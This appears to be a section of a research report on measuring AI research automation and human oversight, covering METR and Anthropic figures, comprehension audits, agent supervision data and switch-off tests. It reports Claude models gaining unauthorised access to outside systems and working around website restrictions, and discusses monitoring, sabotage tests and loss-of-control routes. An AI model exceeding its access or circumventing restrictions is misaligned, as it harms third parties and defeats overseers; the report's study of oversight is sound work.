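Much of the disagreement is about how to read the policy's wording. Cotra's case is strongest on the second condition, which requires only that AI is a plausible cause. METR's estimate of 80% easily meets that standard, and its finding on training compute removes one of the main alternative explanations. Whether the first condition is met is much less clear. METR's ratio of 1.9 is just under two, and the interval extends well to either side. METR also compared the current pace with the average from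 March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace was 18 points a year, rather than the average of 15, the current pace of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while the AECI measures well-specified tasks.

The August statement used yet another comparison, between research with AI and research without it. On METR's central figures, Anthropic would be moving twice as fast as it used to but only 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, so "twice as fast" and "not yet a factor of 2" could both be true. A threshold meant to trigger action should specify one comparison, its starting period and its index.

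On the published evidence, Anthropic is about as likely as not to have met the first condition. If the company waits until it is confident that the pace has doubled, it may wait until late 2027, when any loop would have been running for two years. If the threshold is meant as an early warning, it should count as crossed once the odds are about even, and Anthropic had probably reached that point by October 2026.

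The publication delay is a problem whichever reading is right. METR's doubts about the models of 15 July became public on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's best models would have gained about 9 points in that time, as much as they used to gain in seven months.

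## How much AI research is handed to AI, and how well it is checked

When an AI company delegates research to its models, it can lose control abruptly or gradually. Delegation can speed up the AI R&D feedback loop and lead to an abrupt capability jump. It can also lead researchers to gradually stop reading the code and choosing the experiments, until nobody at the company could correct the work without AI's help. We should expect the delegation rate to rise in both cases, and also in a company that is simply making good use of its tools. To distinguish these three cases, we also need to know how well people check the work they delegate.

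### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure how much AI research is automated and how well people oversee it. In its framework, a company has oversight of its research to the extent that people understand the work and use that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing code for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the work needs (oversight demand) and the oversight the company achieves. Oversight capacity (expertise, staff time and monitoring tools) limits how much oversight a company can achieve, but a company with plenty of capacity may still skip reviews to save time or money.

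Suppose AI agents in one research group produce changes that would take people 200 hours a week to review properly. The group's researchers could spare 150 hours but spend only 90, which leaves a gap of 110 hours. Managers could fill 60 of those hours by insisting on reviews. The other 50 would require more reviewers, better tools or fewer changes.

More automation could widen or narrow the gap between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. AI agents leave detailed logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. If AI writes the code, researchers also have more time to check it. But agents work faster than people and produce more to check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Faster progress also makes each decision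 matter more, because the next model may be a much bigger improvement than the last one.

Chan and colleagues track changes in oversight demand instead of its absolute level, because people disagree about how much speed a company should give up for safety. This makes the gap easier to follow over time within one company than to compare between companies.

### Fourteen metrics, and four that matter most for control

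The paper proposes 14 metrics, which differ in how a company would collect them.

| Source | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; a comparison of people, AI and mixed teams on such tasks; how often oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computing power needed for a given score |
| Staff surveys | Views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
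| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's output; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Company accounts and policies | Number and performance of researchers; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |

The first of the four metrics most relevant to human control is AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. For each decision, the company would survey the people responsible about what AI contributed and how people oversaw it. AI may have proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. This is one of the few metrics that could detect agenda control, in which people keep the final choice but AI selects the options. But the answers are subjective, and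 researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations.

Software could classify the activity on researchers' screens and report the share of their time that goes to coding, designing experiments, directing AI and reviewing its output. A shift from doing research to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation. Review time may rise because people are checking more carefully or because there is more to check, so it needs to be compared with the amount of AI output. The software also can't measure how closely someone is reading, and staff may object to it on privacy grounds.

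To track defects, the company would take a random sample of AI's output and record how each item was reviewed, what was wrong with it and when someone noticed. Suppose AI produces 1,000 changes a month, of which 100 are defective, and reviewers catch 80 of those. A year later it produces 3,000 changes a month with the same defect rate, and reviewers catch 180 of the 300 defects. The number that get past review has risen from 20 to 120 a month. The company could miss this increase if it only counted the defects it found. A company that stops looking for defects will also find fewer, so when they are found matters as much as how many there are.

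Permission lists state which actions AI may take and how much human approval each one requires. They are fairly easy to compile, since a company that uses AI agents has to decide these things anyway, but practice may differ from the formal rules. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, a level of access the company would have refused outright a year earlier. A permission list would show that change but not how carefully people review requests. The same paper reports that users of Anthropic's coding tool approved about 93% of its permission requests, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but a list that said "human approval required" would overstate the control people had.

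Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the 14 metrics are lagging indicators, because they measure automation that has already happened. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and might understate automation to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations check the figures or collect some of them.

### How much of Anthropic's research does AI lead?

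In September 2026, days after its chief executive called for a slowdown, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power.

Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI to measure how much of its research and development is handed to AI. At the "AI leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, and that over 90% was at the level of "AI collaborates" or higher. In March, AI led 1%.

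As with the ARC-AGI-3 scores, steady progress could have produced this apparent jump, because a task counts as led by AI only once AI's part in it crosses the line between two levels. Suppose AI's part in different tasks follows a bell curve, and the whole curve moves up by the same amount each month. If the share of tasks led by AI starts at 1% in March, it would be 2% in April, 5% in May, 9% in June, 16% in July and 26% in August, and would pass 50% in October. So a doubling between August and October would not by itself show that automation was speeding up.

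The figure also depends heavily on what counts as delegation. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. An observer could therefore describe Anthropic's research as 26%, 80% or over 90% delegated, depending on the definition and the month. The 26% figure is the most useful for judging control because it comes with a stated human role. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that people can supervise and approve work at this level without understanding it.

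Computing power may be the hardest of the three measurements to misreport. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. If a company moves chips from serving customers to running its own agents, it is probably automating more of its research. The share that goes to safety is harder to judge, because the company decides what counts as safety work. That share can also fall while the amount rises. If total computing power triples and safety's share halves, safety researchers have 50% more than before, but their computing power has grown more slowly than that of the work they are supposed to make safe.

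Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these metrics, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. That would make the figures much more credible, especially if the evaluators could grade a sample of tasks themselves.

### The decisions people still make

AI research involves choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI is strongest once someone has set a goal. In one recurring test, Claude has to make the training code for a small model run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up.

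Agents can now also run a whole project within limits that people set. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so someone still had to judge how much it was worth.

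Anthropic believes that people are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. That advantage may be shrinking. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Anthropic's best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had done badly, so these figures don't show that models have better judgement than researchers. The rise is more informative, and it is probably real, because each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. However, a Claude judge may favour the way newer Claude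 models write.

Choosing the research direction matters more than its share of the work suggests. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI cuts 90 of them to almost nothing. The project still takes ten days because people have to do the rest. If AI then takes over half of the remaining work, the project takes five days. Its pace has doubled, but AI's share of the work has risen only from 90% to 95%. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck can cause a large acceleration but hardly change the metrics.

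Decisions about research directions have the greatest influence on what AI becomes. A company should report separately who makes them, because handing them to AI would only slightly change an average that includes hundreds of routine tasks. If AI began to lead this work, it would be a warning sign for both gradual loss of control and an abrupt capability jump.

### AI increasingly checks AI

As AI produces more, it also does more of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change to Anthropic's code before the company merges it. In a retrospective test, such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a gain, because the checks in place at the time had missed those bugs. But a reviewer from the same family as the model that wrote the code may share its blind spots.

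Anthropic's staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than a year ago. The company treats this as evidence that Claude's work has improved, and Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a Claude model judged whether those tasks succeeded, and people also intervene less when they have stopped looking closely. Bodkin and colleagues note that the intervention rate doesn't show whether someone understands the code or reacts only when it visibly fails. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models.

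AI models now produce more work than people can read, as a search of Anthropic's records shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth case only in August, seven months after it happened.

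Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This result is reassuring but only a weak test of the method, because a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about one time in 16.

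In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described another group of cases, which the company considers much less severe. Claude had taken actions it should not have on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the practical impact was minimal, informed the agencies and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These malfunctions are not a loss of control, but they show that demand for oversight is rising, since someone has to notice such actions before anyone can correct them.

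A rise in reported incidents is hard to interpret on its own. If a company's agents do twice as much work and its monitoring catches twice as large a share of incidents, the count will quadruple without any change in how the models behave. Companies should therefore report incidents per unit of work and run the same search on old and new transcripts. The delay between an incident and its discovery is also useful to measure, because a delay of seven months would be far too long if capability were rising quickly.

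METR (2026) criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small size and coarse questions, and pointed out that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. The same objection would apply to a survey that simply asked researchers whether they understood their AI-written code.

### Testing whether staff understand the work

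Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which would directly test whether staff understand the research they are responsible for. Auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the staff responsible, much as in the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. The staff would get little notice and could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. At least one of them would need to thoroughly understand each important part of the design, code and process. They would also need to be familiar with the results, but not to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can.

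If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team closed the gap. Repeated failures would lead to wider restrictions. The auditors would not blame individuals, and a failure could not count against anyone in a performance review, which should make staff more willing to admit what they don't know.

A company needs more audits when failures are rarer. The table gives the number of randomly chosen audits needed to find at least one failure with a given probability.

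| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore be enough to find a serious problem, but far too few to follow a trend. To show reliably that the failure rate had risen from 10% to 25%, auditors would need about 100 audits in each of the two periods, which would take about three years at 17 a quarter. Companies that want an early warning will have to combine audits with cheaper measures collected every week.

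Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading AI company, so the grading standards are untested. Few auditors have enough expertise, and those who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it. Staff could also study the work just before the meeting, although short notice would limit this. Passing doesn't show that staff could run or rebuild a system without AI, even if they can explain it. Still, an audit is harder to fake than an approval click, and it tests whether staff can explain the work, which none of the figures from Anthropic or OpenAI measures.

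Audits could also help determine when companies should slow down. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set common capability limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a milestone. Each milestone needs a test that a company can fail. A reasonable first test would be whether staff can explain a random sample of the work they are responsible for.

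### Less comment on each line of code

Bodkin and colleagues studied how review is changing in open-source AI projects, whose records are public. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. The data covered 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes a quarter. By the end, at least 17% of changes showed traces of AI use, and the typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code than in early 2024.

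People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in 2024. The share was about 8 points lower for changes made with AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. Comments per line of code fell much further, to 36% of the 2024 rate for changes made with AI and 46% for other changes. Review was weakest for accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter with automated tools. People reviewed about half of their changes in 2024, but by 2026 the share had dropped below 30%, or to about 40% in projects active throughout.

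Reviewers may be working as hard as before, even though comments per line of code have fallen. A contributor who submits 2.8 times as much code and gets 46% as many comments per line receives about 1.3 times as many comments in total. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different groups of people, but it suggests that reviewers are still reviewing actively and that the amount of code has grown faster than they can keep up with. Some of the fall in comments per line could also be harmless if the newer code is wordier or contains fewer errors.

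AI companies may review changes more or less thoroughly than open-source projects do, because they have more money for review but also more pressure to move fast. Checking only whether a person had reviewed each change would have shown no decline outside the automated accounts, so that measure is not enough on its own.

### Which combinations point to one route

Rising delegation becomes more informative when we combine it with the quality of human checking and the pace of capability growth.

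| Human checking as delegation rises | Pace of capability growth | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps up | Stays on its old trend | Useful automation, with little sign of either route |
| Falls behind | Stays on its old trend | The gradual route |
| Keeps up | Keeps rising | A feedback loop, and the abrupt route if it outruns people's response |
| Falls behind | Keeps rising | The abrupt route, alone or together with the gradual one |

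Falling comprehension is evidence for both routes, but stronger evidence for the gradual one. Suppose it has a probability of 0.8 whenever the gradual route is under way, 0.5 if only the abrupt route is, and 0.2 if neither is. If the four possibilities again start at 25% each, observing it raises the probability of the gradual route from 50% to 70% and that of the abrupt route from 50% to 57%. These numbers are invented, but their order seems right, because even diligent reviewers would be unable to keep up with a fast enough rise in capability.

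When checking falls behind, as in the last row of the table, the cause matters. If reviewers put in as many hours as last year while output has tripled, the gap has widened because there is more work to check, as would happen after a capability jump. If output has barely grown but review hours have halved, people are withdrawing from the work, which fits the gradual route better. The open-source figures look more like the first case. A company could test its own situation by cutting its agents' output for a month, then auditing again how well staff understand the work. If their understanding recovers, the agents had been producing work too fast for staff to follow. If staff still can't explain the work, they have probably lost skills that will take much longer to rebuild.

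Anthropic belongs in one of the last two rows if its doubled pace is part of a loop, and in one of the first two if the pace soon returns to its old trend. Its public figures don't show which row of each pair applies, because it reports how much work AI leads but not how well its staff understand that work. Seventeen randomly chosen audits would almost certainly reveal whether the people responsible for the company's research no longer understand a quarter of it.

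## Delegation by users, firms and governments

Most people who delegate work to AI don't work at AI companies, and few of their employers keep records like those Anthropic keeps on its own research. The best substitute is usage data. Anthropic analyses what customers ask its Claude models to do, and has published a regular index of how people use Claude, a study of how closely they supervise AI agents, and a study of conversations that may have harmed the user's judgement.

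### Whole tasks or shared work?

The Anthropic Economic Index divides conversations with Claude into automated and augmented use. In automated use, the person hands over a task and adds little beyond an instruction ("translate this document") or a request for changes. In augmented use, the person works on the task with Claude, or asks it to explain something or check their work. Claude sorts the conversations, to protect privacy. The January 2026 edition gives the trend for Anthropic's chat product (Anthropic, 2026).

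| Month | Automated | Single instruction, little back-and-forth (part of automated) | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 27% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 39% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 32% | 52% |

Between January and August 2025, the share of single-instruction conversations rose by 12 percentage points. At that rate, it would have reached about 44% in November, but it was 32%. Anthropic thinks new features may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively, and that the underlying trend is still towards automation, though slower than it looked in August. By February 2026, augmented use had edged up to 53%, according to PPC Land, so the split between augmented and automated use had hardly changed over 13 months.

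This doesn't show that people stopped handing over more work, because some of the most heavily delegated tasks were leaving the chat product. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to it and delegate 45 of them. If 20 of the delegated tasks move to a coding agent, the automated share in chat falls from 45% to 31% (25 of 80), even though people are delegating as much as before. Coding has been moving this way. According to the March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% in chat since August and risen by 14% in the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

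Businesses that use the API delegate much more than chat users do. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of API use by businesses as automated, compared with about 50% of chat use. The API figure had fallen sharply by February 2026, but the drop is hard to interpret because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits one job into many small requests. Anthropic counts each request as a separate task, so changes to the software can change the figure.

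In the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a finer measure, rating how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because Claude Code users delegated more within the same kinds of task. For a blog post, for example, people typically went through 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but gave a single instruction in Claude Code. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used the same class of model, Sonnet. A company can therefore increase delegation by changing its product without improving the model, so a rise in delegation is poor evidence of a capability jump.

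### How closely do people supervise agents?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at supervision more directly. It analyses Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, and 998,481 actions that agents took through the API, such as running a program or sending a message.

Half of Claude Code's unsupervised runs ended within about 45 seconds, because it finished, it asked a question or the user interrupted it. This figure hardly changed over several months. But the longest runs, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so the later drop may only reflect how new users work.

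The longest runs lengthened smoothly, even when new models came out. Anthropic infers that people were using less autonomy than the models could already handle. If so, delegation could keep rising for some time even if models stopped improving, as gradual loss of control requires. A capability jump would also leave people using less autonomy than the models could handle.

As people gain experience with Claude, they seem to shift from approving its actions in advance to watching and stepping in. New users let Claude act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users who have had 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work Claude does between two messages from the user. A typical session has about four turns, so if interruptions are independent, the share of sessions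 with at least one interruption rises from 19% to 31%.

Only some interruptions are corrections. Users interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical information in 32% of cases. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they correct Claude or add information in about 3% of turns. These data can't show how many other turns contained mistakes that nobody noticed.

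Outside Claude Code, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of agents' actions in the API data. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

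All these figures are already old. The tasks that models can complete have become several times as long since the study appeared in February.

### When relying on AI distorts a person's judgement

Neither study measures whether delegation harms anyone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined this for individual users in *Who's in Charge?*. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation usually doesn't reveal someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm.

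For an Anthropic paper, researchers analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In these, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them. Severe potential to distort actions, where users hand over many personal decisions, appeared in about one in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

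Actual harm is harder to detect. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

The trend data come from more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't explain all of the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models improve, fewer users complain about simple failures, so troubling conversations make up more of the ratings even if they are no more common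 overall.

Users rated conversations with potential for harm more favourably than the average conversation, so customer satisfaction would be a misleading indicator. Users' views of their own skills may be almost as misleading. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that these self-assessments don't rule out a loss of skill.

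Potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate for any topic, but in less than 1% of those about software development, where people delegate some of the largest tasks. So how much someone delegates is a poor guide to whether AI is distorting their judgement. The study looked at one conversation at a time, so it can't show whether a person is becoming more dependent, and it doesn't cover decisions by institutions, which matter most for loss of control.

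### Firms, wages and public decisions

Firms appear to be at an early stage of delegation. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, as cited by Globaia, a website that tracks AI progress, found that deployment of AI agents was still in single-digit percentages across most business functions. Some firms are far ahead. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

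Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about how AI was changing work at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. Counts of layoffs would therefore miss most of the change, while vacancies and the number of young people entering an occupation should show it sooner. Surveys of firms should also ask whether jobs have been reorganised around AI, because that is harder to reverse than giving staff a new tool.

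Labour's share of national income is a natural measure to watch if people's influence depends partly on the need for their work. Suppose labour receives 60% of income, and AI takes over work that accounted for a twentieth of all wages. If that money goes to the owners of the AI, labour's share falls to 57%. A fall that large would be visible, but globalisation, market concentration and the business cycle also affect the figure, so attributing the fall to AI would take years. Labour's share also doesn't measure who makes decisions, so it would not fall if employees kept their full salaries but approved whatever an AI system recommended.

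Employment figures have the same weakness, because a job can lose many of its decisions to AI and remain in the statistics. The March edition of the index found that in about 49% of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had appeared in Claude conversations at some point. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy up to 2030. Even in scenarios where AI roughly doubles the normal rate of growth, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. If the model is right, AI could take over a great deal of work before employment figures showed anything unusual.

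Governments publish even less about their own decisions. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and the Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms. Both list systems, so a tool that drafts ten letters a year counts the same as one that screens a million tax returns. Informal use is harder to track. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, a use that no register of systems would include.

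| Measure | Is there a regular series? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | Yes, from official business surveys in the US and the EU | How much work each firm delegates |
| Labour's share of income | Yes, in national accounts | Who makes the decisions |
| Employment by occupation | Yes, in official labour statistics | Tasks that AI takes over while the job remains |
| How people delegate to AI | Partly, from Anthropic's index | Comparable data from other AI companies |
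| Public decisions that AI makes or drafts | No | A count of decisions by type and by level of human approval |
| How often people overrule AI | No | Records of objections and their outcome |
| Whether people can spot AI's errors | No | Regular tests with known errors |

The measures in the last three rows come closest to measuring control. Governments could collect them for their own offices without asking any AI company for data.

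### More AI does not always mean less control

One objection to all adoption figures is that using AI more doesn't necessarily mean having less influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, points out that people who use AI to write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered in any important sense, and that many would see this as AI doing valuable work for them.

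Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

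The people who knew most about the task also delegated the most per instruction. An expert's typical request led Claude to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Experts were also about twice as likely to end with a verified success, and when a session ran into trouble, novices gave up in 19% of cases, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. For these users, heavy delegation was partly a sign of competence. A programmer who delegates all the coding can still set the goal, test the result and reject it.

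By contrast, an official in a benefits office might receive an AI recommendation on every claim. The official has a few minutes for each file, can't see how the system weighed the evidence, and would have to write a long justification to disagree. The official formally makes every decision, but in practice the system does, and the official's signature makes the arrangement look safer than it is. This office would satisfy a rule requiring human approval of every action, although the programmer would break it.

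Following advice that one can't assess is not always a loss of control. Sharma and colleagues argue that deference is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that conflict with the person's own values. Patients often can't assess their doctors' advice, but they can usually get a second opinion, and medical schools and regulators set standards for doctors. For the benefits office to be under control in a similar way, someone must be able to overrule the AI, but this could be an independent body that regularly checks the system and can stop it, rather than every member of staff.

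Having many options is also not enough for control. Formal measures of power count how many different outcomes someone could bring about. The forum post gives the example of an AI that hands a person a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The person could then do almost anything but has gained little control, because they can't predict what any button does. An official who can legally reject every recommendation but has no way of knowing which ones are wrong is in much the same position.

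### What to report with a delegation rate

A delegation rate therefore needs several other figures beside it. The table gives invented ones for the programmer and the official.

| Reported figure | Programmer | Benefits official |
|---|---|---|
| Work done by AI | 95% | 95% |
| Stakes | An error takes minutes to undo | An error can leave a family without income for months |
| AI outputs a person approved individually | 10% | 100% |
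| AI outputs a person overruled | 8% | 1% |
| Planted errors the person caught | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The delegation rate is the same for both, and the approval rate ranks them the wrong way round. The rate of overruling is more informative but still ambiguous. If people reject only outputs that are wrong, then

share overruled = share that are wrong × share of errors caught

The official's 1% rate of overruling the system could mean that the system is wrong 1% of the time and the official catches every error. It could equally mean that the system is wrong 10% of the time and the official catches one error in ten, so nine bad decisions in every hundred go through. A falling rate of overruling is just as ambiguous, as is the falling intervention rate among Anthropic's own staff.

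An auditor can settle this by planting errors, as the forum post suggests, and checking whether the official flags them. Twenty planted errors give only a rough answer. If the official catches two, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. That is still enough to rule out the possibility that the official catches most errors. An office with fifty officials could get a precise average in a week. The auditor would have to withdraw the planted cases before they affected anyone.

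A reply to the post fairly objects that such tests focus on the failures auditors expect and miss institutions that spot an error and do nothing, perhaps because they fear liability or respond too slowly. Offices should therefore also record how many objections changed the outcome and how long that took. Some of this information already exists. Britain regularly publishes the share of benefit appeals that succeed. If an office started using AI recommendations and that share then rose, its officials would probably be missing errors. A fall would be weaker evidence that they were catching them, because people may not appeal if nobody can explain the decision to them.

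Offices should also break these figures down by stakes. If an office already delegates nearly all address changes, its overall rate would barely change when it started delegating decisions to stop a payment.

### How far the records can separate the two routes

The detailed usage records come mostly from one company's customers, who are not typical. In Anthropic's linked survey, about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Claude also did most of the classifying, so errors that change between model versions could look like a trend in human behaviour. The studies of Claude Code leave out runs that no user was following interactively. Anthropic describes these runs as a substantial share of activity, and they are probably where people delegate the most.

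Delegation rates are almost worthless for telling the gradual route from the abrupt one, because delegation should rise whether or not either is under way, as it should inside AI companies. A larger sample or more careful collection would not fix this. Suppose the probability that the delegation rate doubles within a year is 0.9 if the gradual route is under way, with or without the abrupt one, 0.85 if only the abrupt route is, and 0.8 if neither is. If the four possibilities (gradual only, abrupt only, both, neither) start at 25% each, observing the doubling raises the probability of the gradual route from 50% to 52% and that of the abrupt route from 50% to 51%.

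A fall in the share of planted errors that officials catch in high-stakes decisions would be far more informative. Suppose the probability of such a fall is 60% whenever the gradual route is under way, 30% if only the abrupt route is, and 10% if neither is. Observing the fall would then raise the probability of the gradual route to 75% and that of the abrupt route to 56%. These numbers are also guesses, but a society that uses AI well should rarely let its checks on serious decisions weaken.

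None of the usage records show whether people could take the work back. Two firms might each delegate 80% of their accounting to AI, but one could return to manual work within a week, while the other has dismissed everyone who knew how. Official business surveys could start to collect this information by asking each firm which of its tasks depend on AI and how long its current staff would need to do them without it. Managers would probably be too optimistic, so statisticians should check a sample of the answers against what happens when those firms switch the AI off for a day.

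## Can people still take over? Experiments and past failures

An organisation depends on an AI system when it has low fallback capacity, meaning its people would struggle to take the work back. It can use AI heavily without depending on it, as long as it keeps enough people who know how to do the work.

Dependence on AI is a better sign of gradual loss of control than use of AI, because gradual loss happens in large part through the loss of staff and skills. After an abrupt capability jump, people could lose control of a powerful system while most offices could still return to manual work, since skills would not have had time to fade. A reduced ability to return to manual work does not prove danger, because prosperous societies also let old skills go. It matters most for tasks where errors are serious and someone might need to overrule the system.

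Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. The most direct test is to switch the AI system off for a set period.

### A switch-off test

Three results are worth recording: how long staff take to restore the service, how good their decisions are, and how much work piles up. Suppose a city's permit office receives 200 applications a day and its AI system decides 90% of them. The office switches the system off for ten working days in 2027 and again in 2029. It counts the service as restored once staff decide 160 applications a day.

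| Result | 2027 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applications AI normally decides | 90% | 90% |
| Staff decisions on day 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Staff decisions on day 10 | 180 | 100 |
| Time to restore the service | 3 days | Not within 10 days |
| Decisions made in 10 days | 1,660 | 640 |
| Share correct, according to an audit | 95% | 85% |
| Backlog after 10 days | 340 | 1,360 |
| Time to clear the backlog with AI back on | 7 days | 27 days |

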